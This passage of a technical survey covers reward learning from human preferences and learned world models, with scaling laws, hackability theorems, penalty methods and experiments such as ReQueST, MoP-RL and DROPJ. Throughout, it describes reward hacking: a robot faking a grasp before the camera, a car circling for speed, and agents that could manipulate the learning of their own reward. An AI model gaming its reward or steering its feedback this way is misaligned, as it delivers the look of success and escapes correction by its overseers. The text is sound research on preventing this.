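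More answers reduce the effect of random mistakes, but they don't help when people can't see what matters. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, and so received a high learned reward without grasping it. If a fake grasp and a real one look the same on video, extra labels only reinforce the high reward for both. A second camera would solve this particular problem, but the designer would have to foresee the need for one. The synthetic labellers in the REED experiments answer 10% of queries wrongly, which imitates random mistakes but not this kind of error.

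### Cues that accompany good behaviour

A learned reward can fit every human answer and still reward the wrong thing. Suppose that in all the labelled clips of Car Racing, the car's speed is proportional to the number of tiles it reaches. A reward based only on speed can then predict the same answers as one based only on tiles. The network may learn to reward speed, which is displayed at the bottom of the image, and a policy trained on that reward may drive in fast circles on the grass.

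Researchers call it causal confusion when a learned reward depends on something that accompanied good behaviour and not on what made it good. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) makes the more general point that learned rewards often fail outside the behaviour in their training data, citing McKinney et al. (2023) and Tien et al. (2023).

For language models, one such cue is the length of a response. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without fitting a separate reward. Smaller models and models that had moved less from their starting point relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between quality and distance from the starting point, but it did not stop quality from falling with further training and may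 have made the fall worse.

The direct remedy is to ask people to compare clips that separate the two cues, such as one of a fast car on the grass and one of a slow car on the track. An ensemble of reward networks can help find such clips and can also make the policy more cautious. Suppose three networks fit the labels equally well, but the first puts all its weight on speed, the second puts half, and the third puts none. For a car that circles at speed 10 and reaches no tiles, they predict rewards of 10, 5 and 0. If the policy trains on the lowest of the three predictions, it gets no reward for circling.

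The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) lists such uncertainty estimates as a practical direction for preventing exploitation of the learned reward. Like ensembles of transition models, they can miss an error that all the members share. If speed is easier to learn than tiles, all three networks may learn speed, and their agreement will look like confidence. An ensemble also can't detect an error in the labels, since every member learns from the same people.

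### Over-optimisation

Training a policy on an imperfect learned reward usually improves its behaviour at first. With further training, the learned reward keeps rising, but the behaviour eventually gets worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

Measuring the fall requires a true reward to compare with, which real preference learning lacks. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of the human. They trained a second reward model, the proxy, to imitate the gold model's judgements, and then trained a language model, the policy, to score highly under the proxy. They plotted both scores against the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point, which measures how far training had changed the policy's choices.

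For reinforcement learning, the gold score follows the formula

R(d) = d (α − β ln d), where d = √KL

R is the gain over the starting policy. The constants α and β depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data it was trained on. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d* = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd*. The gain returns to zero at e × d*, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. If α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score peaks at a KL of 20 with a gain of 1.8, and by a KL of 148 the policy is no better than at the start. The proxy score is still rising at that point, so it can't be used to detect the decline.

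Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning moved further from the starting policy than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same effect. The relation between proxy score and gold score was similar for both methods, so the failure comes more from the proxy than from the training algorithm.

Larger policies started out better and gained less from training, but their gold scores peaked at about the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold was about the same. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that these results come from only two policy sizes. It also cites work in which more capable agents often reached a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than less capable ones. However, in another test it cites, which trained models directly on comparisons, a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimised less than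 a 1-billion-parameter one. It is not yet clear whether more capable policies are safer or more dangerous in this respect.

The shape of the curve has held up better. The 2024 study of direct training on comparisons used GPT-4's judgements of the responses in place of a gold reward, and the formula fitted them with half the error of a quadratic curve. These methods over-optimise even though they have no separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds that the best stopping distance must depend on how many comparisons the proxy learned from, and asks how a designer should set it for a given number.

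These curves do not directly show how quickly quality falls as judged by people. *The Veto Variable* notes that the "ground truth" in the original study is itself a reward model. A proxy that learns from another reward model may share some of its errors, and the gap between the two scores would not show them.

### Fresh labels during training

A learned reward can fail if people stop giving feedback too early, as the endless Pong rallies showed. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining the reward model on updated feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round of retraining helps less than the last.

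The formula for the gold score suggests why. Divide a total distance d into k equal stages and refit the reward before each one. If every stage follows the same curve, the total gain is

k × (d/k) × (α − β ln(d/k)) = d (α − β ln d + β ln k)

With α = 1 and β = 0.4, a single stage that reaches d = 12.2 gains nothing. Two stages gain 3.4 over the same distance, and four gain 6.8. Each doubling of the number of stages adds the same amount, so the second stage adds as much as the third and fourth together. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the distances of the stages add up and that people can judge late behaviour as well as early behaviour. They may not be able to once the policy has learned to produce convincing failures.

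An agent that learns its reward while optimising for it also has some influence over what that reward will be. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses such an agent, which may manipulate the learning process, refuse to learn, or choose actions that are worse under every reward it considers possible. A car that could foresee how people's answers would change its reward might avoid producing any clip that would make the reward harder to earn.

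Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that would prevent an agent from manipulating the process that learns its reward. A learning process is unriggable if the agent can't steer it towards a reward that is easier to optimise. It is uninfluenceable if it works by learning facts about the environment, which the agent's actions can reveal but not alter. The usual preference-learning loop is partly protected because its policy maximises the current learned reward and does not plan for how people's later answers will change it. This protection is weaker for an agent that can predict its own training.

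### Low error does not guarantee a good policy

A low training error often isn't evidence that a learned reward is safe to optimise. Lukas Fluri explains why in *The perils of optimizing learned reward functions*, a summary of a 2025 paper written with Leon Lang, Joar Skalse and others. The training error is an average over the labelled data, but the policy can move to behaviour that is rare in those data.

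In the analysis, the training data come from a distribution D over states and actions. The error of the learned reward R̂ is its average distance from the true reward R under D, as a fraction of the range of R. A policy's regret is the share of the possible return that it misses, from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. D is safe if every learned reward with an error of at most ε leads to policies with regret below some limit L.

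If D gives every state and action some probability, a small enough ε always makes it safe. A sufficient condition is

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of returns / range of rewards) × min D × L

The term min D is the probability of the rarest combination of state and action. It matters because an average error of ε can include an error as large as ε/min D on that combination. The first two factors together are never more than 1/√2. A 10-by-10 maze with four actions has 400 combinations of state and action. If D covers them all equally and L is 0.1, the condition requires an average error below 0.018% of the reward range. If one combination has a probability of one in a million, the average error must be below 0.000007%. Fluri and colleagues prove that the condition can't be loosened by more than a factor of √2, so a better proof could not make these limits much less strict.

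For a fixed ε, D is unsafe whenever there is a bad policy whose states and actions have a total probability below ε under D. Suppose driving in circles from the starting line makes up 0.5% of the labelled steps, and the designer accepts an average error of 1%. A learned reward could be correct everywhere else and give every step of circling the highest possible reward. Its average error would be at most 0.5%, and circling would be an optimal policy.

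Collecting more varied data does not always help. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies that have no states and actions in common, every data distribution D is unsafe. For example, if ε = 0.01 and there are 100 such policies, the probabilities D gives to their states and actions can't add up to more than 1, so at least one policy gets 1% or less. Fluri and colleagues argue that this is plausible for chatbots, which can give a harmful answer in very many styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space. Such answers are so rare in the training data that a reward model could score them highly with almost no effect on its error.

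These results concern the worst case. One badly wrong reward with a low error is enough to make D unsafe, even if no real network would ever learn that reward. Fluri and colleagues accept that deep learning usually does better than its worst case, and they leave open how many observed failures have this cause. The result does mean that a low training error alone is not enough to rely on.

### When two rewards are hackable

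Skalse and colleagues ask when a proxy could be safe however hard an agent optimises it. They call two reward functions R₁ and R₂ hackable on a set of policies if the set contains π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. Model exploitation has the same definition with two transition models in place of two rewards.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. If the robot can only clean a room or leave it, a proxy that rewards both the attic and the bedroom is not hackable. It gives no reward for the kitchen, but it never reverses the owner's ranking.

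That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic and the kitchen, for a true return of 2 and a proxy return of 1. Another cleans the attic and, nine times out of ten, the bedroom, for a return of 1.9 under both the true reward and the proxy. The owner is better off with the first policy, but the second scores higher under the proxy.

The first theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalises this. If the set of policies contains an open subset, as the set of all policies does, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one gives every policy the same return. The argument resembles the one for transition models but is simpler. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit counts F(s, a), the expected discounted number of times it takes action a in state s. The return is Σ R(s, a) F(s, a), so it rises fastest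 in the same direction at every point. As with transition models, restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies doesn't help, and neither does restricting it to nearly deterministic ones.

The second theorem is more encouraging. For any reward on a finite set of policies, there is another reward that ranks the policies differently, is not constant, and forms an unhackable pair with the first. One can find it by rotating the original reward's direction gradually towards its opposite and stopping when two policies first tie. The new reward no longer distinguishes between those policies, but it does not reverse the order of any two policies.

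In 2026, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrected this theorem. The original statement required only two policies with different visit counts. But if there are exactly two policies and the true reward prefers one, a proxy can only agree, disagree or give both the same return, so it can't be unhackable and non-constant while ranking them differently from the true reward. The theorem also fails whenever all the policies' visit counts lie on one line, because the rotation then makes every policy tie at once. The corrected theorem excludes this case, which rarely occurs in practice.

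Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" because it takes into account policies that are excellent in reality but score badly under the proxy, even though training would be unlikely to find them. Their example is that an agent won't solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. A hackable proxy also does not always lead to hacking, and careful designers have usually avoided it in practice. Skalse and colleagues still recommend treating a learned reward as a tool for producing a policy in a controlled setting, and validating that policy before deployment.

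### Rewriting a wrong transition model as a wrong reward

The shared definition raises the question of whether errors in the transition model and errors in the reward are interchangeable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that they are in one direction. Suppose policy π is better in the real environment T, and π′ is better in the learned model T′. Leave the true transitions in place and define a new reward from the two policies' real visit counts:

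R′(s, a) = F^π′(s, a) − F^π(s, a)

The difference between the policies' returns under R′ is then

J_R′(π′) − J_R′(π) = Σ [F^π′(s, a) − F^π(s, a)]² > 0

So π′ scores higher under R′, while π scores higher under the true reward, which makes the two rewards hackable. In the maze with the false shortcut, π takes the real route and π′ walks into the wall. R′ is positive for pushing against the wall and negative for the steps that only the real route uses. An agent that knew the maze perfectly but had R′ as its reward would prefer the same bad policy as an agent that had the true reward but a wrong map.

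The construction uses T′ only to pick out the two policies. It reproduces one reversed ranking but none of the model's other predictions. It shows that some reward can reverse any given strict preference between two policies, but it is not a practical way to convert a faulty simulator into a faulty reward.

The reverse construction fails because some rewards don't depend on what happens next. Let R give 1 for every use of action a₁, and let R′ give 1 for every use of a₂. The two rewards rank a policy that always picks a₁ and a policy that always picks a₂ in opposite order, so the pair of rewards is hackable. But under R, the first policy gets 1 at every step and the second gets 0, wherever the actions lead, so no error in the transition model can reverse their ranking.

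The symmetry between rewards and transition models also does not hold for finite sets of policies. The corrected second theorem guarantees that a proxy reward can differ from the true one and still be safe, but no such guarantee exists for transition models. The counterexample has two states, two actions and three policies. One policy earns a reward at every step, one never does, and one earns a reward only in the first state. Every possible transition model ranks them in the same order, so no model can be both different in its ranking and unexploitable. This failure of the guarantee is harmless, and it does not show that a planner with a short list of policies is in danger.

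Behind these differences is the fact that the return is linear in the reward but not in the transition probabilities.

A further difference, which probably matters more to someone building an agent, is that acting on a wrong transition model produces observations that contradict its predictions, while nothing the agent observes contradicts a wrong learned reward. The car circling on the grass gets the observations and the learned reward that were predicted. Only a person's judgement, or other evidence about what people want, can reveal the mistake.

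### Keeping the policy near its starting point

A learned reward is most reliable near the behaviour that people compared, so a common remedy is to penalise the policy for moving away from that behaviour. In most work on language models, the penalty is a multiple of the KL divergence between the new policy and the starting policy, and is subtracted from the reward.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that penalizing the policy for moving away from its starting point raised the proxy score at a given distance, but did not measurably improve the gold score at that distance. This suggests that the penalty works like stopping training early, by limiting how far the policy moves. Fluri and colleagues prove that the penalty offers no worst-case guarantee. If every prompt has some bad response that the starting policy is sufficiently unlikely to give, a learned reward can predict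 people's choices almost perfectly and still lead to a bad policy, even with the penalty.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose a different penalty, based on a less strict definition of hacking. A proxy is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 across the states and actions that the starting policy visits. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the starting policy. In a traffic simulator, for example, the true goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under normal human driving, but a policy that maximises average speed blocks the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

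Let g be the policy's gain in proxy reward and G its gain in true reward, each in standard deviations under the starting policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

G ≥ (1/r) [ g − √((1 − r²) χ²) ]

χ² measures how much the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from the old policy's. It is the average of μ(s, a)/μ₀(s, a) − 1 over the new policy's visits, where μ and μ₀ are the shares of visits that the new and old policies make to each state and action. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1.5 and χ² = 4 guarantee a true gain of at least 0.375. If further training doubles the proxy gain to 3 but raises χ² to 36, the guaranteed minimum falls to −0.75, and the true reward may have dropped below its starting level.

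This χ² penalty grows much faster than the usual KL penalty for behaviour that is rare under the starting policy. If driving in circles makes up 0.5% of the starting policy's visits, a policy that only drives in circles has a KL divergence of at least 5.3 but a χ² divergence of at least 199. The χ² penalty also compares the states that the policy reaches, not just the actions it chooses. In a simulator of diabetes treatment where the proxy reward includes the cost of insulin, giving slightly less insulin each time barely changes the distribution of actions, but over many steps it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

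Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five environments, with five runs for each setting. These are the median true rewards, where higher is better:

| Environment | Starting policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
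| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

Without a penalty, the policy ended up worse than it started in every environment. The usual KL penalty prevented most of the damage but brought almost no improvement for pandemic control or glucose. The χ² penalty recovered most of the possible gain for glucose, but for pandemic control it still left the policy far below one trained on the true reward. A policy that must stay near ordinary behaviour can't discover a much better strategy, even if optimising the proxy would have led to one.

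Of the five proxy rewards, only the one in the language model experiment was learned from preferences; the other four were handwritten. Even that experiment used a larger reward model in place of the true reward. The advantage of χ² over KL for the language model was 0.13, less than the 0.27 spread between the KL runs. The experiment treats the whole response as a single action, so comparing states adds nothing. Comparing states should matter more for language models that act over many turns or use tools.

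Setting the strength of the penalty is also harder in practice than in these experiments. In theory, the strength should be proportional to √(1 − r²), but computing r requires the true reward, and the table shows results for whichever strength gave the highest true reward. A designer with only a learned reward would have to estimate r from further human judgements. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses such judgements to correct the proxy itself, and proves that optimising the corrected reward produces a policy no worse than the starting one.

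## Learning the reward from people inside a learned transition model

A planner like the one in PETS can use any reward function, so several methods combine model-based and preference-based learning. They fit a transition model to recordings without rewards and use it to generate imagined rollouts. They then ask a person to judge the rollouts, fit a reward function to the answers, and plan with the learned transition model and the learned reward.

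In ordinary preference learning, the agent has to perform a behaviour before anyone can judge it. For example, a car has to leave the road before a person can mark that as bad. With a transition model, the person can instead judge a prediction of the car leaving the road. The car can also practise under each new version of the learned reward without real driving. The drawback is that the predictions people judge may be wrong.

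### ReQueST

ReQueST, the method by Reddy and colleagues, searches its transition model for clips whose labels are likely to improve the learned reward. In Car Racing it has five steps:

1. The car drives at random, and the program fits a transition model to the recordings.
2. The program searches for four imagined clips of 50 steps: the one with the highest predicted reward, the one with the lowest, the one on which four reward networks disagree most, and the one that differs most from clips the person has already labelled.
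3. The person labels every step as good (the car reaches new road), unsafe (it is off the road) or neutral (it is on road it has already covered).
4. The program refits the reward networks and searches again, until the person is satisfied with what the clips show.
5. The car drives in the real environment, using model predictive control with the transition model and the learned reward.

The clips with the highest predicted reward help catch reward hacking early. In a navigation task, the first labels came from demonstrations that moved up and to the right towards a goal. The learned reward wrongly kept rising beyond the goal, so the program proposed positions in the far corner. A simulated user labelled them neutral, which corrected the reward before any agent acted on it. The clips with the lowest predicted reward supply examples of failure, which are rare in ordinary driving. In Car Racing,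 omitting these clips hurt performance more than omitting any other type.

A search for extreme clips can also turn up nonsense. ReQueST therefore maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J(τ) measures how well the clip τ meets the search criterion, p(τ) is its probability under the transition model, and λ sets how realistic the clip has to be. In Car Racing, clips from a loose search were hard to understand. The best results came from requiring every frame to follow from the one before according to the transition model.

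The designer picks the constants that turn labels into rewards. In Car Racing, the formula is

r̂ = 10 × P(good) − 1 × P(unsafe)

A step with a 60% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being unsafe therefore scores 5.9. In the navigation task, the constants are 1 and −10, so the same step would score −0.4. The person identifies good and unsafe steps but does not decide how much risk to accept for a given amount of progress.

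In Car Racing, ReQueST's agent scored higher than agents whose clips came from real driving, largely because the real clips rarely showed the car off the road. In the navigation task, Reddy and colleagues trained the reward with the agent starting in one corner, then moved the start close to a trap. ReQueST's agent never entered the trap. The comparison methods had not learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

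The navigation result is weak evidence for learned transition models, because Reddy and colleagues wrote that task's transition model by hand and let the search place the agent anywhere on the map. When they kept the agent's original starting position, ReQueST did no better than methods that used clips from the real environment.

### ReQueST with human contractors

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) replaced the simulated users with paid contractors. The agent sees a small arena in first person and has to eat three apples, one behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off the edge.

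Twenty contractors explored the arena for a total of 160 hours, trying to avoid danger, and produced about 10 million frames for the transition model. One contractor then watched 50-frame clips generated by the model and drew a curve for each to rate every moment from −1 to 1. The 700 curves took 10 hours, so the transition model needed 16 times as much human time as the reward.

The curves measured how close the agent was to the nearest apple. An agent that maximised such a reward would walk up to an apple and stand there without eating it. Rahtz and colleagues prevented this by adding a hand-coded bonus, so part of the goal still came from a programmer. The agent got 100 points when the predicted reward suddenly fell from at least 0.7 to at most 0.1, as happens when it eats an apple and the apple disappears.

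In the arena without walls, this training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training a model-free agent on the true reward. Nearly all the remaining falls were the contractors' mistakes while exploring. The finished agent ate two of the three apples on average. Removing every recording with a fall from the transition model's data did not significantly change the finished agent's safety, perhaps because the contractor had already given low values to moments when the agent was merely near the edge.

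### MoP-RL

In MoP-RL, Liu and colleagues ask the person only to choose between two imagined clips. The clips come from planning that the agent has to do anyway:

1. The agent explores without a task reward, either at random or with a bonus for unfamiliar states, and the program fits a transition model.
2. The agent acts in the real environment, planning every step with the transition model and the current learned reward. As in PETS, the planner refines its action sequences over several rounds.
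3. At one random moment in each episode, the program saves some imagined rollouts from every round of planning.
4. The program picks the most informative pairs, and the person chooses the better rollout in each.
5. The program refits the learned reward at regular intervals, and the agent continues with the new version.

Rollouts from the last round of planning are often too similar to compare, so the program also saves rollouts from earlier rounds. To choose pairs, it uses an ensemble of reward networks and calculates

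information = H(answer) − average of H(answer | network)

H is entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain an answer is. Suppose one network gives a probability of 0.9 that the person will prefer the first rollout, and another gives 0.1. Their average is 0.5, so H(answer) is 1 bit. Each network's own prediction is less uncertain, with an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the expected information is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If both networks gave 0.5, H(answer) would still be 1 bit, but the expected information would be 0 because the answer could not show which network is right.

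A few demonstrations can provide initial training data for the learned reward. The program trains a policy to imitate them and runs it inside the transition model with varying amounts of random action. It then ranks the rollouts from least to most random, on the assumption that more randomness makes a rollout worse, and trains the reward on this ranking without human labels.

ReQueST finishes learning the reward before its agent acts on it, whereas MoP-RL's agent acts in the real environment while the reward is still being learned. Early mistakes in MoP-RL's reward can therefore affect the agent's real behaviour.

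### Counting every interaction

Liu and colleagues compared MoP-RL with PEBBLE on a maze, first with the agent's position as input and then with images, and on a task in which a robot arm scratches an itch on a person's arm. A synthetic labeller that made no mistakes answered every query, and both methods received the same number of answers on each task. Their headline comparison covers only the rollouts during reward learning. Adding the earlier exploration gives a different picture:

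| Task and method | Answers | Earlier exploration | Training rollouts | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, positions: PEBBLE | 60 | 150 | 200 | 350 | 100% success |
| Maze, positions: MoP-RL | 60 | 1,000 | 30 | 1,030 | 100% success |
| Maze, images: PEBBLE | 1,000 | 5,000 | 3,300 | 8,300 | 0% success |
| Maze, images: MoP-RL | 1,000 | 2,000 | 800 | 2,800 | 25% success |
| Itch scratching: PEBBLE | 80 | 150 | 100 | 250 | Reward −46.1 |
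| Itch scratching: MoP-RL | 80 | 2,500 | 8 | 2,508 | Reward −26.9 |

In the maze with positions, MoP-RL needed about a seventh of PEBBLE's training rollouts but almost three times as many interactions in total. Two demonstrations cut MoP-RL's training rollouts from 30 to 18, which hardly changes its total interactions.

MoP-RL therefore saves rollouts only if several users share its transition model. If each new user needs 30 rollouts with MoP-RL and 350 with PEBBLE, MoP-RL needs fewer in total from the fourth user onwards. However, PEBBLE's early exploration doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, so several users could share it too. In that case, each method needs 1,150 rollouts in total for five users, and MoP-RL needs fewer from the sixth user onwards. These calculations assume that one transition model is good enough for all the users' goals, which the experiments did not test.

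On the image maze, MoP-RL did better with fewer interactions even for a single user. Ten demonstrations raised its success rate from 25% to 69%. These percentages come from only 16 test runs each, and the itch-scratching averages from only four. Liu and colleagues also had to adapt PEBBLE to images themselves, which may partly explain its failure.

MoP-RL also trained the simulated Hopper robot to do a backflip. The labeller's answers came from a reward formula that Christiano and colleagues wrote for comparison in 2017. The transition model needed 5,000 exploratory trajectories.

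### DROPJ

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, let a person drive inside the world model to produce the clips. Their method, DROPJ, also asks separate questions about safety. In Car Racing it has four steps:

1. The program fits a world model to recorded drives without rewards. Kazantzidis and colleagues made the recordings by playing 600 games, mostly driving safely but sometimes leaving the road on purpose.
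2. A person drives inside the world model with the arrow keys for ten games of about 30 seconds, crashing as often as they like.
3. The program picks random pairs of 20-step clips from these imagined drives. For each pair, the person answers whether the first clip is safe and whether the second is. If both are safe, the person also says which is better or calls a tie.
4. The program fits a reward to the answers, and the car drives in the real environment. Its planner compares 15 action sequences, each 15 steps long, executes the first four actions of the best one, and plans again.

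Driving by hand replaces ReQueST's search for useful clips, which took over three minutes of computing for every 50-step clip. Kazantzidis and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately and measured the time needed to reach each version's best result:

| Source of clips and type of label | Labels | Answering | Producing clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReQueST: search, step labels | 3,675 | 102 minutes | 242 minutes of computing |
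| Driving by hand, step labels | 2,205 | 61 minutes | 5 minutes of driving |
| Driving by hand, comparisons | 500 | 62 minutes | 5 minutes of driving |
| DROPJ: driving by hand, comparisons and safety questions | 500 | 66 minutes | 5 minutes of driving |

The safety answers change the labels in the Bradley–Terry loss. If only the first clip is safe, the label μ is 1. If both are safe and the person prefers the first, μ is 0.75. The loss for a pair is lowest when the predicted probability equals μ. For μ = 0.75, the first clip's total reward must be ln(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.1 higher than the second's. For μ = 1, no finite difference minimizes the loss, so training keeps pushing the safe clip's reward further above the unsafe one's.

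Kazantzidis and colleagues present the priority for safety as a theorem, but they show only that safety labels affect the loss more when predictions are uncertain. This does not guarantee that the finished agent will be safe. Any two unsafe clips also count as a tie, so people cannot directly indicate that a serious crash is worse than a brief slide onto the grass.

### DROPJ's results

DROPJ's agent took no unsafe steps in the real environment during training. A model-free agent with access to the true reward spent roughly 50,000 training steps on the grass and reached an average return of about 2,800. This version of the game gives 10 points for a new tile and takes away 1 for driving on the grass or kerb. When a second person answered DROPJ's questions, the resulting agent averaged 2,086 and never touched the grass in ten test episodes. Its return did not differ significantly from that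 of the agent trained on the first person's answers (p = 0.68).

The figure of zero for training excludes the unsafe driving in the 600 recordings, whereas Rahtz and colleagues counted their contractors' falls. Kazantzidis and colleagues recommend including some failures in the recordings, for example by letting a vehicle gently touch foam barriers, so DROPJ moves part of the danger to an earlier stage.

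The agent that Kazantzidis and colleagues trained differs from the model-free agent in both its source of reward and its use of a transition model. A model-based agent given the same recordings and the true reward could also train without new unsafe steps, but they did not test one. The absence of unsafe steps in training is therefore weak evidence that people's answers are a better source of reward.

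Comparisons between the human-trained versions are more informative, because all of them use the same world model:

| Comparison | Difference in return | Difference in time on grass |
|---|---|---|
| Search or driving by hand, both with step labels | p = 0.06 | p = 1.00 |
| DROPJ or step labels, both with driving by hand | p = 0.0002 | p = 0.015 |
| DROPJ or comparisons with ties allowed, but no safety questions | p = 0.006 | p = 0.02 |

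DROPJ beat step labels on both measures. Safety questions led to less driving on grass than ordinary comparisons did, but also to a lower return. With safety questions, the car slowed down before bends, while the version without them sometimes cut across the grass or spun out. Each test compares ten episodes from the best trained agent of each type, so it doesn't measure how much the results would vary with new answers or a new training run.

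The world model did not have to be very good for this task. When trained on 25 recorded games instead of 600, it could barely reproduce bends, but DROPJ's return and safety fell only slightly. With 10 games, planning failed and the car managed only trivial driving. In both tests, Kazantzidis and colleagues collected new imagined drives and new answers inside each weaker model.

Wrong answers did far more damage when a pair included an unsafe clip than when both clips were safe. When Kazantzidis and colleagues changed 60% of the answers about safe pairs, DROPJ's return fell somewhat, but the car still stayed almost entirely on the road. For pairs with an unsafe clip, DROPJ kept some of its safety with up to 10% of the answers wrong, but broke down above 15%. The two labellers disagreed on 23% of the safe pairs, but gave conflicting answers on only about 2% of the pairs with an unsafe clip.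 This is encouraging, but both labellers understood the rules well, and two people can't show how often an untrained or tired labeller would make a serious mistake.

The learned reward also relied on colour. The car drove nearly as well when only the grass or only the road changed colour, but much worse when both changed. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest that the reward identified road by its grey colour and grass by its green.

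In a harder version of the game with potholes and other cars, labellers named the most serious problem in each pair, and each type of problem had its own weight. Lowering the weight for hitting cars led to more collisions, as expected, but the car also hit more potholes because collisions pushed it into them. Designers therefore can't set such weights independently when one accident leads to another.

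### When a person rewards the transition model's mistake

A person watching an imagined rollout sees the agent's behaviour and the transition model's errors together. In the maze example from Bhamidipaty and colleagues, a person asked which rollout does the task better may choose the false 3-step route through the wall. The learned reward then favours the steps that the transition model got wrong.

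Correcting either the transition model or the learned reward may leave the other wrong. Suppose people's answers have raised the reward for moving right at the wall. If new data correct the transition model, the agent can predict that this move will leave it where it is, but it still gets the learned reward for the move, so it might push against the wall repeatedly. If new answers correct the reward but the transition model stays wrong, the agent will still predict that the shortcut works.

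The damage depends partly on the learned reward's inputs. In MoP-RL's mazes, the reward depends only on the state, so the move into the wall has no separate reward. A preference for the short route then mainly trains the reward model to favor positions near the goal, as it should. The transition model would still have to be corrected.

A synthetic labeller can make the same mistake as a person. The one in MoP-RL's mazes, which Liu and colleagues describe as free of errors, compares rollouts by how far they get towards the goal, so it would favour a rollout that got further by passing through a wall.

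DROPJ handles visible errors by letting labellers skip a pair of clips. Of 600 pairs shown to two labellers, both skipped 172, some because the imagined picture had broken down and others because the choice was unclear. Skipping keeps the worst clips out of the reward's training data but doesn't correct the transition model. It also works only when people notice the error. They can easily see another car vanish, but may not notice that the tyres grip slightly too well in a bend.

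Less serious errors also made the labels less reliable. The world model's images showed the track's tiles so faintly that a person labeling individual steps had to infer whether the car had reached a new tile, for example from the gas pedal and the approaching bend.

### Asking which rollout is more realistic

Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose dynamics learning from human feedback, in which people judge which of two imagined rollouts is more realistic and their answers are used to train the transition model itself. Someone who prefers the 3-step route for reaching the goal should still reject it as physically impossible.

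It uses the Bradley–Terry loss, but replaces a segment's total reward with its log-likelihood under the transition model T̂:

ℓ(σ) = Σₜ log T̂(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

P(first is more realistic) = 1 / [1 + exp(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁)]

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.8 that the agent will pass through a wall and 0.2 that it will stay where it is. When a person compares these two outcomes, the formula gives a probability of 0.8 that they will find passing through more realistic. If they choose staying put, the pair adds −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61 to the loss. Training then makes staying put more likely relative to passing through.

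A person's choice between two predicted next states contains much less information than an observed transition. If both predictions are wrong, the choice shows only which is less wrong, while an observation gives the correct next state. The loss also depends only on the ratio of the probabilities the model assigns to the two predictions, so training can reduce it while lowering both and moving probability to an outcome nobody has compared.

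The experiments show how much labelling this takes. A synthetic labeller preferred whichever prediction was closer to the true next state. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, a model trained from scratch on a million labels had an average error of 0.0181, compared with 0.0198 for a model trained on 1,000 observed transitions. Results were also close in the number puzzle 2048. In a sliding-tile puzzle, the model trained on a million labels did far better, with an error of 0.01 against 0.66. Contractors in the 2017 experiment needed 3 to 5 seconds per answer. At that rate, a million labels would take about 830 to 1,400 hours.

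RENEW is a more practical version that repairs an existing transition model. It repeats four steps:

1. The program finds the states where an ensemble of three transition models disagrees most.
2. It starts from these states more often than from others, picks random actions, and generates several possible next states for each.
3. The labeller picks the most realistic one, which gives one label for each of the alternatives it beats.
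4. The program retrains the models on these labels and recalculates where they disagree.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested RENEW on maze models that had each learned from 500 recorded transitions. They compared it with the same training on states chosen uniformly at random, using 1,600 labels in both cases. The table gives the share of transitions that the models predicted correctly:

| Maze size | Before repair | Random states | RENEW |
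|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

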